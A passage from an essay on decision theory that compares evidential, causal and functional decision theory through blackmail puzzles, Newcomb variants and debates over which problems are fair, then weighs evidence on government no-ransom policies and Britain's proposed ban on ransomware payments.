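The loss is very large in an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, called Evidential Blackmail. An artificial agent has invested in a company, and there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will force the chief executive to resign, costing the agent $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent sends it a message on the same terms as the termite letter and asks for $100 million. An agent that follows EDT receives the message 99.6% of the time and so pays an average of $99.6 million. The average loss from the scandal itself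 is only 0.004 × $150 million = $600,000.

A follower of EDT still pays even if the predictor is sometimes wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance of termites and he predicts wrongly 1% of the time. Once the letter has arrived, the chance of termites is about 0.1% if she pays and about 92% if she refuses. She therefore expects to lose about $2,100 by paying and about $917,000 by refusing.

Defenders of EDT often argue that people who know themselves well won't make this kind of mistake. If a hidden condition affects what I do by giving me certain desires, and I already know I have those desires, then my act is no further evidence about the condition. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit this defence to the philosopher Ellery Eells, point out that it doesn't work here. Even if the homeowner knows all her desires and knows that she will pay, the wording of the letter still connects paying with a sound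 house.

### Two different reasons for refusing

A follower of CDT refuses because paying can't change whether there are termites. However likely she thinks an infestation is, paying would only leave her $1,000 poorer.

A follower of FDT also refuses to pay. She asks what would be different if her procedure returned "pay" on receiving the letter. That would change when the predictor sends letters, but not whether she has termites.

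We can see how their reasons differ by asking each of them, when she has received the letter and has termites, what would have happened if she had paid. The follower of CDT answers that she would still have received the letter and would have lost $1,001,000, which would require the predictor to have made a mistake. The follower of FDT answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and never sent the letter, but that she would still have had termites.

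XOR Blackmail is much less controversial than Mechanical Blackmail because the two rules agree about it. In Mechanical Blackmail, a refuser who gets a letter would have done better to pay, and the argument for refusing depends on counting the letters that refusers never receive. In XOR Blackmail, refusing is better even for someone who takes the letter as given and ignores the lifetime score. Schwarz can therefore refuse to pay the termite predictor without contradicting anything he has said about Stormy.

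Among people who hold a termite letter, all the payers have sound houses and all the refusers have termites. The payers therefore lose $1,000 each and the refusers lose $1,000,000 each, the same figures as in the last row of the table for Mechanical Blackmail. A follower of EDT might take this as a reason to pay. Paying would have reduced a refuser's loss to $1,000 in Mechanical Blackmail, but it would have raised a refuser's loss to $1,001,000 in the termite case. A fixed-situation score that tests only the choice therefore has to give both rules the same houses as well as the same letter.

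Levinstein and Soares think XOR Blackmail is fatal to EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that it supports Lewis's old charge that EDT recommends managing the news and so "commends the ostrich as rational". But they prefer an example without such an exotic predictor.

In their example, kidnappers have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to release John or torture him. They put him in a cell for two rounds. In each round a light flashes, and it is red 90% of the time if they are going to torture him and 10% if they aren't. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

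If John refuses to pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, the red light might be one he has already paid for, which would make it weaker evidence. The chance of torture then falls to between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying does not affect the coin. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar.

Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument relies on a disputed view about how to weigh evidence when you don't know what time it is. XOR Blackmail doesn't rely on that view, so the two examples support each other. They also discuss a defence by Ahmed, who would compare a theory to an ostrich only if it recommended manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. They agree that EDT doesn't recommend this. But John still pays only for a less worrying light, whatever we call the mistake.

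A reader commenting on *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* defends EDT in another way. The reader argues that blackmail is essentially a violent attack, and that any decision rule will do badly if attackers single out its followers. Losing money to such an attacker wouldn't show that EDT is a bad theory, just as attacks on CDT's followers wouldn't refute CDT.

This reply doesn't work for the termite predictor, because he considers only whether homeowners would pay, not which theory they follow. A homeowner who would refuse can't lose money to him. The reply also addresses only the complaint that EDT attracts letters. A follower of CDT could still object that, once the letter has come, the homeowner gains nothing by paying $1,000, because either she has no termites or paying won't get rid of them.

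## The punisher of a named rule

The termite predictor considers only whether a homeowner would pay. Someone else might treat her well or badly solely because of the decision rule she follows. Schwarz raises this possibility against FDT by imagining a person who gives followers of FDT choices between bad and worse options, and gives followers of CDT great options. An engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime in that environment would be wise not to make it follow FDT.

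Suppose the punisher lets followers of FDT choose between losing 100 and losing 101, and lets everyone else choose between gaining 100 and gaining 101. A follower of FDT loses 100, and a follower of CDT gains 101. A fool who always picks the worse option gains 100, which puts him 200 ahead of the follower of FDT, although she made the best choice available to her. If all three faced the same pair of options, the followers of FDT and CDT would tie and the fool would come last, so the punisher changes the ranking only on the lifetime score.

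### No rule does best everywhere

The same trick works against any rule. Call the rule R, and suppose the punisher can tell its followers from other people. He offers them −100 or −101, and offers everyone else 100 or 101. Then, for every other rule R′:

L(R) ≤ −100 < 100 ≤ L(R′)

This argument applies whatever R recommends. For every rule, there is an environment in which all the others have a higher lifetime score, so no rule has the best lifetime score in every environment. This includes flexible rules such as "Follow whichever rule does best where you live", because someone could punish people for following those too.

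A rewarder can also make a terrible rule look good. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet. This rule depends on how the options are worded. Its follower takes one box if the options are "one box" and "two boxes", but takes both if they are "both boxes" and "one box". Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume a standard wording for the options. The rule does badly in most problems, but it does very well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it. If the alphabetical chooser loses 1 on each of a thousand everyday choices and then collects a reward of 5,000, he finishes 4,000 ahead of a sensible person.

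This would not persuade anyone to adopt the alphabetical rule as a theory of rational choice. A follower of CDT can say the same about one-boxing, arguing that Newcomb's predictor also rewards people for having a bad rule. Yudkowsky and Soares answer first that we already know from other problems that the alphabetical rule is bad, whereas whether one-boxing is irrational is what is in dispute. Their second answer, which Greene also gives, is that the predictor responds only to the choice she expects, however people reach it.

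### What makes a problem fair

The second answer leads to their idea of a fair problem, one in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They say FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in all such problems, provided the agent's beliefs are accurate, and they present this as a promising result so far. They haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, and they grant that fairness still needs a precise definition.

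"Behaviour" has to include more than what the agent actually does. In Mechanical Blackmail, a refuser who never gets a letter does nothing at all, and she is safe because of what she would have done if one had come. The version of the paper that Schwarz refereed spoke of "actual and counterfactual" behaviour, which is clearer. We can call the full list of what an agent would do, for each thing she might observe, her policy. The definition then becomes:

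Fair problem: expected payoff = *f*(policy)

Unfair problem: expected payoff = *f*(policy, rule)

We can test for this by replacing the agent's rule with another that leads to the same policy in the problem, and seeing whether her prospects change. In Newcomb's problem, all one-boxers have the same prospects, whatever rule they follow. A victim of Schwarz's punisher, by contrast, could escape punishment by switching to a slightly different rule that he doesn't recognise, even if all her choices stayed the same.

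On this definition, the payoff in a fair problem depends only on the policy, so nobody can do better than the person with the best policy. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy at once, by comparing the outcomes that would accompany each one. CDT compares acts while holding the forecast fixed, which can lead to a worse policy. So the claim that FDT wins in fair problems is close to true by definition. It remains open whether fair problems are the right ones for judging a rule.

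Schwarz makes a similar complaint. He can vaguely see a reading of the definition on which followers of FDT do better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is "tailored to FDT". A follower of CDT would say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which you can't control. A defender of EDT could read "depends" in terms of evidence, and Schwarz thinks EDT would then often do better than FDT. Followers of all three theories can accept the definition as worded and still disagree about which problems are fair.

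A reader commenting on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a post in defence of FDT, puts the CDT view more sharply by arguing that the predictor punishes people who pick the most useful option in their situation. Since usefulness depends on causes and effects, the reader says, she is in effect punishing people for following CDT. This argument seems too quick. A hot stove burns exactly those people whose rule tells them to touch it, and we don't call the stove unfair. Newcomb's predictor would also give the million to a follower of CDT who had bound himself in advance to take one box. The reader could answer that the stove burns people *because* they touch it, while the box is empty before anyone chooses. But that returns to the original disagreement about causation, which calling the predictor fair or unfair doesn't help to settle.

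### Losing to your own copy

Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that their definition has trouble with a punisher who never asks about anyone's rule. Suppose someone has a copy of an agent that follows FDT and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while agents that follow CDT or EDT might win.

This game passes the test above. If the copy goes left, anyone who goes left loses and anyone who goes right wins, whatever their rule. Yet the game seems rigged against Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing how she does with how Carl would do against a copy of himself. They don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

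Contributors to the LessWrong forum devised two harder cases for an earlier relative of FDT, and both also apply to Fiona. In one, an agent chooses one of ten numbered boxes. A predictor has simulated a follower of FDT facing this same choice and put $1 million in the box the simulation was least likely to take, breaking ties in favor of the lowest number. The simulation can do no better than choose at random, so all ten boxes tie and the money goes into box 1. Fiona also chooses at random and wins 10% of the time. Carl can work all this out, so he takes box 1 and wins every time.

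The other case uses the two boxes from Newcomb's problem, but the predictor decides what to put in the opaque box by simulating a follower of FDT, whoever the player is. Fiona reasons that the simulation will do whatever she does, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Because the simulated agent also took one box, the opaque box is full for every player. Carl faces identical boxes, takes both, and gets $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than Fiona.

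A defender of FDT can say that Fiona and Carl weren't in the same position. If Fiona's procedure had returned "two boxes", the simulation would have done the same and she would have found only $1,000. Carl could take both boxes without losing anything. This explains well why Fiona chooses as she does, but it relies on FDT's own account of what depends on what, whereas Carl sees two people who had the same boxes and thinks Fiona took less.

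It may also be unclear whether a game contains a copy of Fiona. MacAskill asks us to imagine a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might be computing different answers, or the same answers in a different notation. MacAskill thinks this depends on how we interpret the displays, not on any fact about the machines themselves. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses the example in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* to argue that FDT rarely gives a definite recommendation. The example also raises a problem for fairness, because if there is no fact about whether the other player runs Fiona's procedure or merely behaves like her, there may be no fact about whether the game is unfair to her.

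### Newcomb's Revenge

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a demon who punishes people for what they would do in a different game. Everyone agrees that you do better if you bind yourself to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor makes her forecast. Wolfgang Spohn has suggested that we should all do so, even if we may never meet her. One argument for this is that being a one-boxer matters only in Newcomb's problem, where it helps.

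Schwarz replies with a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes and the options are the same as before, but a demon has tried to find out what you would do in Newcomb's original problem. She has put a million in the opaque box if you would take both boxes there, and nothing if you would take one.

Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since nobody loses anything by it. If the predictor and the demon never err, the payoffs are:

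| What you would do in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

A person who plays each game once does $1,000 better as a two-boxer. More generally, let *p* be the share of Newcomb's problem among the games of these two kinds that you play. Being a one-boxer is better when:

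999,000 × *p* > 1,000,000 × (1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above about 50.03%, so one-boxers come out ahead if they meet the predictor even slightly more often than the demon. Schwarz thinks that neither game is more far-fetched and that, without more information about the world, we can't say which disposition is better to have. He also sees no reason to call either game less fair, since in each someone pays a million to people with a certain disposition.

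Yudkowsky and Soares had already mentioned a mind reader who gives a million only to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They exclude such cases because they require the outcome to depend on behaviour in the problem at hand, and they say that no theory is safe if people can be punished in one problem for behaving rationally in another. Schwarz's two games do differ in this way. In Newcomb's problem, people who get different amounts have usually done different things, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge they all do the same thing and some leave with a million more than others. So the games aren't completely analogous, although Schwarz says they look that way.

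The difference matters for judging whether a rule gives good advice within a problem, but it matters much less to someone choosing a rule for an agent. She has to give the agent one disposition for Newcomb's problem, and the agent loses as much from the demon's response to that disposition as it gains from the predictor's.

Schwarz also assumes that followers of FDT one-box wherever they live, which *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* shows is false. The post treats the demon as simulating you playing Newcomb's problem, and works out the payoff for each pair of answers, one from the simulation and one from the real player. Two-boxing in both pays the most, $1,001,000. A follower of FDT who knows that only the vengeful demon is around will therefore two-box even when someone tells her that this is the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and the demon will reward her for it. FDT does badly only when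 the simulated player wrongly believes that it is in the ordinary problem.

In the comments, a reader objects that a simulated player could hardly know which game the real player is in without realising it was simulated. The reply is that the simulated player needs only accurate beliefs about which games and simulations exist. Suppose the predictor's game is worth $1,000, the demon's is worth $1 billion, and a follower of FDT cares about both. If she hears that she is in the $1,000 game, she should two-box, because she might be the simulation in the $1 billion game.

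So a well-informed follower of FDT who meets both games at the stakes in the table would one-box when *p* is above 50.03% and two-box when it is below. This protects FDT from Schwarz's demon, but FDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem now depends on how common quite different demons are. A player who has never heard of them may still one-box and lose out later as a result.

### Are vengeful demons rare?

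The other reply to Schwarz is that both games are possible but one is much more common. In April 2023 a reader of Schwarz's post pointed out that people constantly decide whether to trust someone with power over them by judging that person's character. The trusted person could later gain a little by abusing the trust, but people who would do that don't get the job in the first place. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, and the reader thought vengeful demons were rare by comparison.

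We have good reason to expect this, because an employer who picks honest people loses less to theft and so has a motive to look for them. Schwarz's demon, by contrast, gets nothing in return for her million. But real people can also profit from punishing good dispositions. A criminal gang, for example, might promote only people who would betray an outsider who trusted them. So whether trustworthy people do better overall depends on where they live. Most of us probably live where such employers are more common than such gangs.

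Schwarz answered that the argument may rest on too simple a picture of what people want. If people cared only about money, everyday life might well be full of Newcomb's problems. But real people also care about doing the right thing, their integrity and their reputation. A follower of CDT who cares about such things will honor an employer's trust without needing FDT. The reply about trust therefore supports being trustworthy, and FDT is only one way to be so. It also doesn't show that the two games differ in principle, since a town with enough gangs would reverse the result.

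### Procreation

Schwarz's next case, which involves no demon or punisher, concerns a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant chance that he would never have been born. So FDT recommends that he have children, and he is miserable as a result. A follower of CDT in his place takes his own existence as given, has no children, and lives well.

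Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with children 40, and never existing 0. Let *c* be the chance that he would not exist if FDT advised against having children. A follower of FDT compares 40 with 100 × (1 − *c*), so he has children if *c* is above 60%.

Several of Schwarz's readers thought this story makes no sense. One, in January 2019, asked why the father had children, since they made him miserable too. Presumably the father reasoned in the same way about the grandfather, and so on back to some ancestor who had no such reason and would have stayed childless, in which case the man couldn't exist. In October 2022 James, the reader who had also objected to the blackmail case, argued that the father's own existence didn't depend on his choice in the way the son's does, so the father must have faced a different choice and the two decisions are no longer linked.

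Schwarz replied that he had never said the father faced the same choice, only that the son has reason to believe he did. CDT and EDT can handle the case without paradox, and Schwarz said he was willing to be corrected about FDT by someone who applied it properly.

The regress can be stopped. Suppose a founder exists whatever happens, and up to nine generations of descendants follow him, one man in each. All of them follow FDT, and none knows his place in the line. If their shared procedure returns "have children", all ten men exist and each has a life worth 40. If it returns "don't", only the founder exists, and his life is worth 100. A man who thinks he is equally likely to be any of the ten expects 40 from having children and 0.1 × 100 = 10 from not having them, so he has children. The founder has the same evidence as the others, and his only error is about his probable place in the line.

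So the case can be coherent, though it has to be set up carefully. A commenter on Heighn's first defence of FDT also doubted that a father's decision depends on his son's in the way FDT requires, since the father presumably never simulated him. That doubt is reasonable for real families, but it doesn't apply if we stipulate that the father ran the same procedure on the same information.

If we do stipulate it, FDT has a lower lifetime score than CDT. If one of the descendants had CDT instead, he would lose nothing, because his father has already had him, and his life would be worth 100 instead of 40. Schwarz explains that FDT goes wrong here by its own follower's standards because it evaluates what would follow if FDT *in general* recommended the act, not only the effects of the agent's own disposition. It therefore gives the son credit for something that his having the rule did not bring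 about. Someone choosing a rule for the whole line at once might still choose FDT, because under CDT nine of the ten men would never live.

Heighn objects that Procreation punishes people for following FDT, since the story names the rule the father followed. He offers a parallel case in which the father followed CDT, and says that followers of FDT live happily there while followers of CDT don't exist. But the parallel fails because a father who follows CDT has no children, whatever rule they would have followed, so the follower of FDT doesn't exist either. If some accident produces a son anyway, the son does equally well under both rules.

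Heighn's other variant is better. The father followed whatever rule the son follows, so no particular rule is named in the story. Followers of FDT then have children and exist, and followers of CDT don't exist. But we can no longer compare two sons of the same father, as we can in Schwarz's version.

The argument continued in September 2023 in a debate between Heighn and omnizoid. Heighn had claimed that followers of FDT can't do better than having children in this case. Omnizoid answered that they could follow CDT. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn replied that "Following CDT wasn't an option", because the man was choosing whether to have children, not which rule to follow. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid responded that people who take his advice do better, while those who take Heighn's are miserable.

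Heighn is right about what the man is choosing. But when he earlier defended FDT's refusal to pay blackmailers, he asked readers which decision theory they would want to run, knowing they might meet a blackmailer. If that is a good question to ask about blackmail, it is also a good one to ask about Procreation, where the answer is CDT.

### Attempts at an exact definition

A better definition of fairness might separate these cases. On the simplest definition, a problem is fair if the players' payoffs depend only on their acts. This excludes the punisher of FDT. But the definition is not enough when other players base their acts on predictions, as Newcomb's predictor does, because we then also need to know which predictions they may use.

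Forum discussions have raised awkward examples for any definition of fairness. A predictor who pays people for *approving* of one-boxing, whatever they actually do, ought to count as unfair. So should a player who cooperates only with people who have blue eyes. But suppose a second player cooperates only with people the first would cooperate with. She considers only how a game would go, yet she still favours people with blue eyes. One proposed repair lets players respond to what you would do in other problems, as long as those problems are also fair. This makes the definition refer to itself, and its proposer wasn't sure it could exclude every hidden preference.

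That repair also makes Newcomb's Revenge count as fair again. If a fair player may respond to your conduct in other fair problems, and Newcomb's problem is fair, then the demon is a fair player. A stricter definition that counted only behaviour in the present problem would exclude the demon, but it would also exclude many ordinary people, such as an employer who asks how an applicant treated their last firm. It seems hard to write a definition that includes the employer but excludes the demon, since both judge people by what they would do in other situations.

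Agent Simulates Predictor raises a different difficulty. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent simulates the predictor, learns what she has predicted, treats the contents of the opaque box as settled and takes both boxes. She can't simulate the agent, but she can work out by general reasoning that it will take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that couldn't run the simulation might have taken one box and got the million. In the oldest post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page, cousin_it presents it as an example problem for decision theories. In a later post, Chris Leong asks whether it is fair.

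*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar bargaining game. Two players, A and B, each choose a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they chose. Otherwise both get nothing. B can predict A perfectly, and A knows this. A can therefore choose 9, and B's best response is to choose 1, so the player with more predictive power does worse.

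The payoffs in the bargaining game depend only on the two numbers, so it looks fair. Agent Simulates Predictor is harder to classify. The predictor wants to know only what the agent will do, but how well she can predict that depends on how the agent decides. Two agents that would both take one box might get different treatment because she can follow the reasoning of only one of them. If that makes the problem unfair, then many real dealings are unfair too, since people generally find some strangers easier to read than others.

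### Do the unfair problems cancel out?

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* uses unfair problems to attack the claim that FDT gets its followers the most utility. Some of its examples are jokes, such as that academic philosophers will think you silly if you adopt FDT, which will make you sad. Others are closer to Schwarz's punisher, such as a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. Bentham's Bulldog also uses a version of Newcomb's Revenge, and says that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way because it makes your money depend on your judgement about a decision problem.

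This conflates believing a decision theory with acting as it recommends, and the replacement test separates the two. The government would torture a believer in FDT who had never acted on it, while Newcomb's predictor would give the million to a fierce critic of FDT who happened to take one box. The author also says, as Schwarz does, that each theory has its own idea of which gains count, and this point is stronger.

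*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies to Bentham's Bulldog with an argument from symmetry. For every problem that rewards people for following CDT, one can invent another that rewards people for following FDT. Newcomb's Revenge also has a counterpart, Newcomb's Apology, in which someone fills the opaque box for people who would take *one* box in the original problem. One-boxers get $1,001,000 and two-boxers $1,000. If matching problems get equal weight, the unfair ones cancel out, leaving only the fair ones, and FDT wins many of those.

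We can write the argument out, keeping the post's assumption that followers of FDT one-box in the original problem. Let *n*, *r* and *a* be the weights of Newcomb's problem, the Revenge and the Apology. Let *k* and *d* be the weights of two games that simply give $1,000,000 to followers of CDT and to followers of FDT. FDT's total lead over CDT is:

999,000 × *n* − 1,000,000 × *r* + 1,000,000 × *a* − 1,000,000 × *k* + 1,000,000 × *d*

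If *r* equals *a* and *k* equals *d*, the last four terms add up to zero and FDT leads by 999,000 × *n*. This result depends on those equalities. Schwarz, for example, pairs the Revenge with Newcomb's problem. If *r* equals *n* and the other weights are zero, CDT leads by 1,000 × *n*.

Equal weights are reasonable if we know nothing about who the agent will meet. The post compares unfair problems to a world in which torture victims secretly enjoy being tortured. We rightly ignore that possibility when deciding how to treat people, and its opposite is just as conceivable. This symmetry argument works against hypothetical punishers, but someone who learned that her government really did torture believers in FDT would no longer have any reason to give that case the same weight as its opposite.

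### What a punisher is evidence of

Schwarz's punisher is therefore a good reason not to install FDT in agents he can punish. But he doesn't show that FDT gives bad advice, because he would do the same damage whatever FDT recommended. Similarly, the alphabetical chooser's reward doesn't show that alphabetical order is a good basis for choosing.

Stormy, by contrast, punishes a willingness to pay. She doesn't care whether Donald would refuse because he follows FDT or because he follows CDT and is too proud to give in. CDT recommends that a man with Donald's actual aims pay, so her threats are a consequence of what the rule recommends. Someone who judges a rule by all the effects of what its followers would do should count her threats against CDT. Parfit and Schwarz reject that standard, but they can't dismiss Stormy as just another person who punishes people for following a particular theory.

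In practice, the name of a rule may also serve as a clue to behaviour. A lender might turn away everyone who says they follow CDT because she expects them not to repay once they have the money. If she is right about selfish borrowers, her policy is evidence that following CDT loses them loans. If she also turns away followers of CDT who care about keeping their word and would repay her, they lose loans only because of the label. They could address this by showing her how they behave, without changing their decision rule.

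## Governments that refuse to pay ransom

The case for a rule of refusing depends on the premise that threateners mostly leave known refusers alone. In the thought experiments, this is true by stipulation. Some governments publicly refuse to pay kidnappers, so we can use their record to check whether the premise holds for real threateners.

The American policy goes back to March 1973, when the terrorist group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this, he answered that the government would not give in to blackmail. The hostage-takers heard the news and within hours killed two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, notes that this answer became general policy without any review of the alternatives.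 Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation in the 1970s, adds that Washington originally aimed to make host governments take responsibility for foreign diplomats. Deterrence became the main argument later. Britain has a similar policy.

### More captives or worse fates

Refusing can change how many of a country's citizens kidnappers take, and also what happens to the captives. Let N be the number of captives and *d* the share of them who never come home. Refusing saves lives among potential hostages only if:

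N(refuse) × *d*(refuse) < N(concede) × *d*(concede)

This has the same form as the break-even rate for refusing blackmail, except that a government chooses the rule and the hostage suffers any harm that results from refusing.

In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries whose governments reportedly make concessions, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Their model treats kidnappings as random events whose average rate can jump at dates inferred from the data. They found that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group. For 1978–2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

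The 87% figure is an estimate of the increase in kidnappings that the United States and Britain avoided. It doesn't mean kidnappings of their citizens fell. Jenkins counts an average of eight kidnappings of Americans a year since 1970, so at that rate an 87% increase would mean about seven more each year. Brandt and his colleagues still expect terrorists to seize Americans and Britons over grievances and for publicity.

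The countries that officially refuse are not pure refusers, either. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which kidnappers won some concession, from any source:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans were slightly more likely to get something than kidnappers of citizens of conceding countries. After 2001, they were a little less than half as likely. Both groups of countries in the comparison therefore sometimes reward kidnappers, and the effect might be larger for a country whose citizens never brought kidnappers anything.

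*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the American think tank New America, provides evidence about *d*. It uses public information on 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. Of the Americans, 43% died, remained in captivity or were unaccounted for, compared with 19% of all the Westerners. The gap was wider among captives of jihadist groups. These groups freed 81% of hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. None of the four Americans ISIS held in Syria came home, but it released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages.

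The no-concessions policy probably explains only part of this gap, since jihadists also wanted revenge on the United States. Jenkins cites a West Point study in which Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found that jihadists murdered 32% of their British captives, while other kidnappers murdered only 6% of theirs. British policy was the same in both cases. But some of the other kidnappers wanted cash and got it from private parties. Loertscher and Milton also point out that jihadists are similarly hostile to France, yet release many more French hostages.

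France changed its approach in 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue an aid worker in Niger. President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French deaths that New America recorded came after the failed rescue. A change within one country is better evidence than a comparison between countries, because the kidnappers' attitude to France presumably stayed much the same. However, five of the twelve died during rescue attempts or in reprisal for real or threatened raids, so unpaid ransoms can't account for all the deaths. France also kept paying some ransoms.

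The two sets of figures together give a rough estimate. Suppose jihadists take 100 citizens of a country that refuses to make concessions, and would take 187 if it made them. At the American rate, 75 of the 100 would not go free, while at the European rate of 19%, about 36 of the 187 would not. Refusing then spares 87 people from captivity but leaves about 39 more people dead or in long imprisonment. This assumes that policy explains the whole difference in outcomes between American and European hostages. If 40% of American hostages would have failed to come home even under a policy of concessions, about 75 people would be lost under either policy, and above 40%, refusing would be better. Nobody knows the true figure. The estimate also leaves out the people whom terrorists kill with the ransom money, which Jenkins suggests thinking of as the number of rifles it would buy.

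### Why the studies disagree

New America finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. Since 2001, kidnappers have taken 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. The United States and Britain, which strictly refuse to pay ransom, therefore rank first and fourth. Jenkins reaches a similar conclusion from a database that starts in 1970, in which Americans and Britons are the two most frequent victims.

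Brandt and his colleagues ask how many Americans kidnappers would have taken under a different policy, so these counts don't refute them. To compare the risk to an American and to a French citizen, we would also need to know how many of each were within the kidnappers' reach. Jenkins notes that Americans and Britons are almost everywhere, and that French citizens may be easier to find in North Africa.

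Another difficulty is that many kidnappers take whoever they can get. In some countries, criminal gangs seize people and sell them to terrorist groups, who then decide how to use them. In such cases a hostage's nationality affects what happens after the kidnapping but not who gets kidnapped, as Loertscher and Milton conclude from their data. They allow that ransoms may still encourage kidnappers to expand their operations. If so, both findings could be correct, because ransoms would lead to more kidnappings but the extra victims would come from refusing countries as well as paying ones. A country that refused on its own would suffer all the harm of refusing but share the benefit with every other country.

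Kidnappers may also have trouble telling which governments refuse to pay. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, and the kidnappers seized more people while the sales continued. The American policy against paying ransom has never covered payments by families and employers, and the US government has often let other governments make concessions for American citizens. In 2014 a jihadist group in Syria released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after negotiations with Qatar. Everyone involved denied paying a ransom, but Qatar had reportedly arranged ransoms for Europeans. A kidnapper who follows such cases might reasonably conclude that taking an American hostage is worthwhile.

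There are also few cases to study. Jenkins's data show between one and 19 kidnappings of Americans a year, which makes it hard to detect a policy's effect. One incident can move a country up the rankings, as when kidnappers in Niger took 22 Italians at once. The databases also differ in coverage. Jenkins's source lists 94 kidnappings of Americans from 2000 to 2016, while New America, which counts individual hostages and includes those taken by pirates, lists 225 over a slightly shorter period.

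Some of the clearest evidence comes from South America around 1970, where neighbouring countries tried different policies:

- Brazil released 15 prisoners in return for the American ambassador in 1969. Its guerrillas went on to kidnap other diplomats, and got 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one.
- Uruguay refused, but its guerrillas continued to kidnap people, often for publicity and without making any demand.
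- Argentina's government refused too, so guerrillas turned to company executives, whose employers paid. Demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

Kidnappings had declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the destruction of the guerrilla groups, often by brutal means. He thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it. Concessions can encourage kidnapping even if refusing doesn't deter it, because kidnappers may have other reasons to kidnap that remain when a government stops rewarding them.

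### Britain's ban on ransomware payments

Criminals who use ransomware, software that locks or steals data so that they can demand payment, are less interested in publicity. They mostly want money, so refusing to pay should work better against them. In the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025), the British government argued that criminals put time into an attack because they expect the victim to pay. It wanted to give the country "a reputation that the UK does not pay". One proposal was to ban payments by public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations.

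Such a ban is a form of binding. A hospital that has lost its patient records may have good reason to pay, as Donald does once Stormy has made her demand. The law would remove that option before any attack, so that attackers would have nothing to gain from attacking a hospital.

According to the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), 72% of respondents to a public consultation supported the targeted ban, and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. These figures measure the opinions of people who chose to respond, and are weak evidence of what criminals will do.

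Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, doubts that criminals will respond to a partial ban on ransom payments. In RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers' ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), he argues that ransomware is "largely an opportunistic crime" and that only a full ban would probably get criminals' attention. In another comment for RUSI, he says attackers are unlikely to learn which organisations British law treats as critical infrastructure. Those organisations might then be no less likely to be attacked, and the ban might make it harder for them to recover.

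Suppose an attack takes $1 worth of a criminal's effort, a ransom brings in $100, and 30% of victims pay. An indiscriminate attacker expects to gain $29 from each attack. If a ban stops a quarter of those payments, he still expects 0.225 × $100 − $1 = $21.50, so he continues. He would stop only if fewer than one victim in a hundred paid. These numbers are invented, but they show why a partial ban may do little when attacks take little effort.

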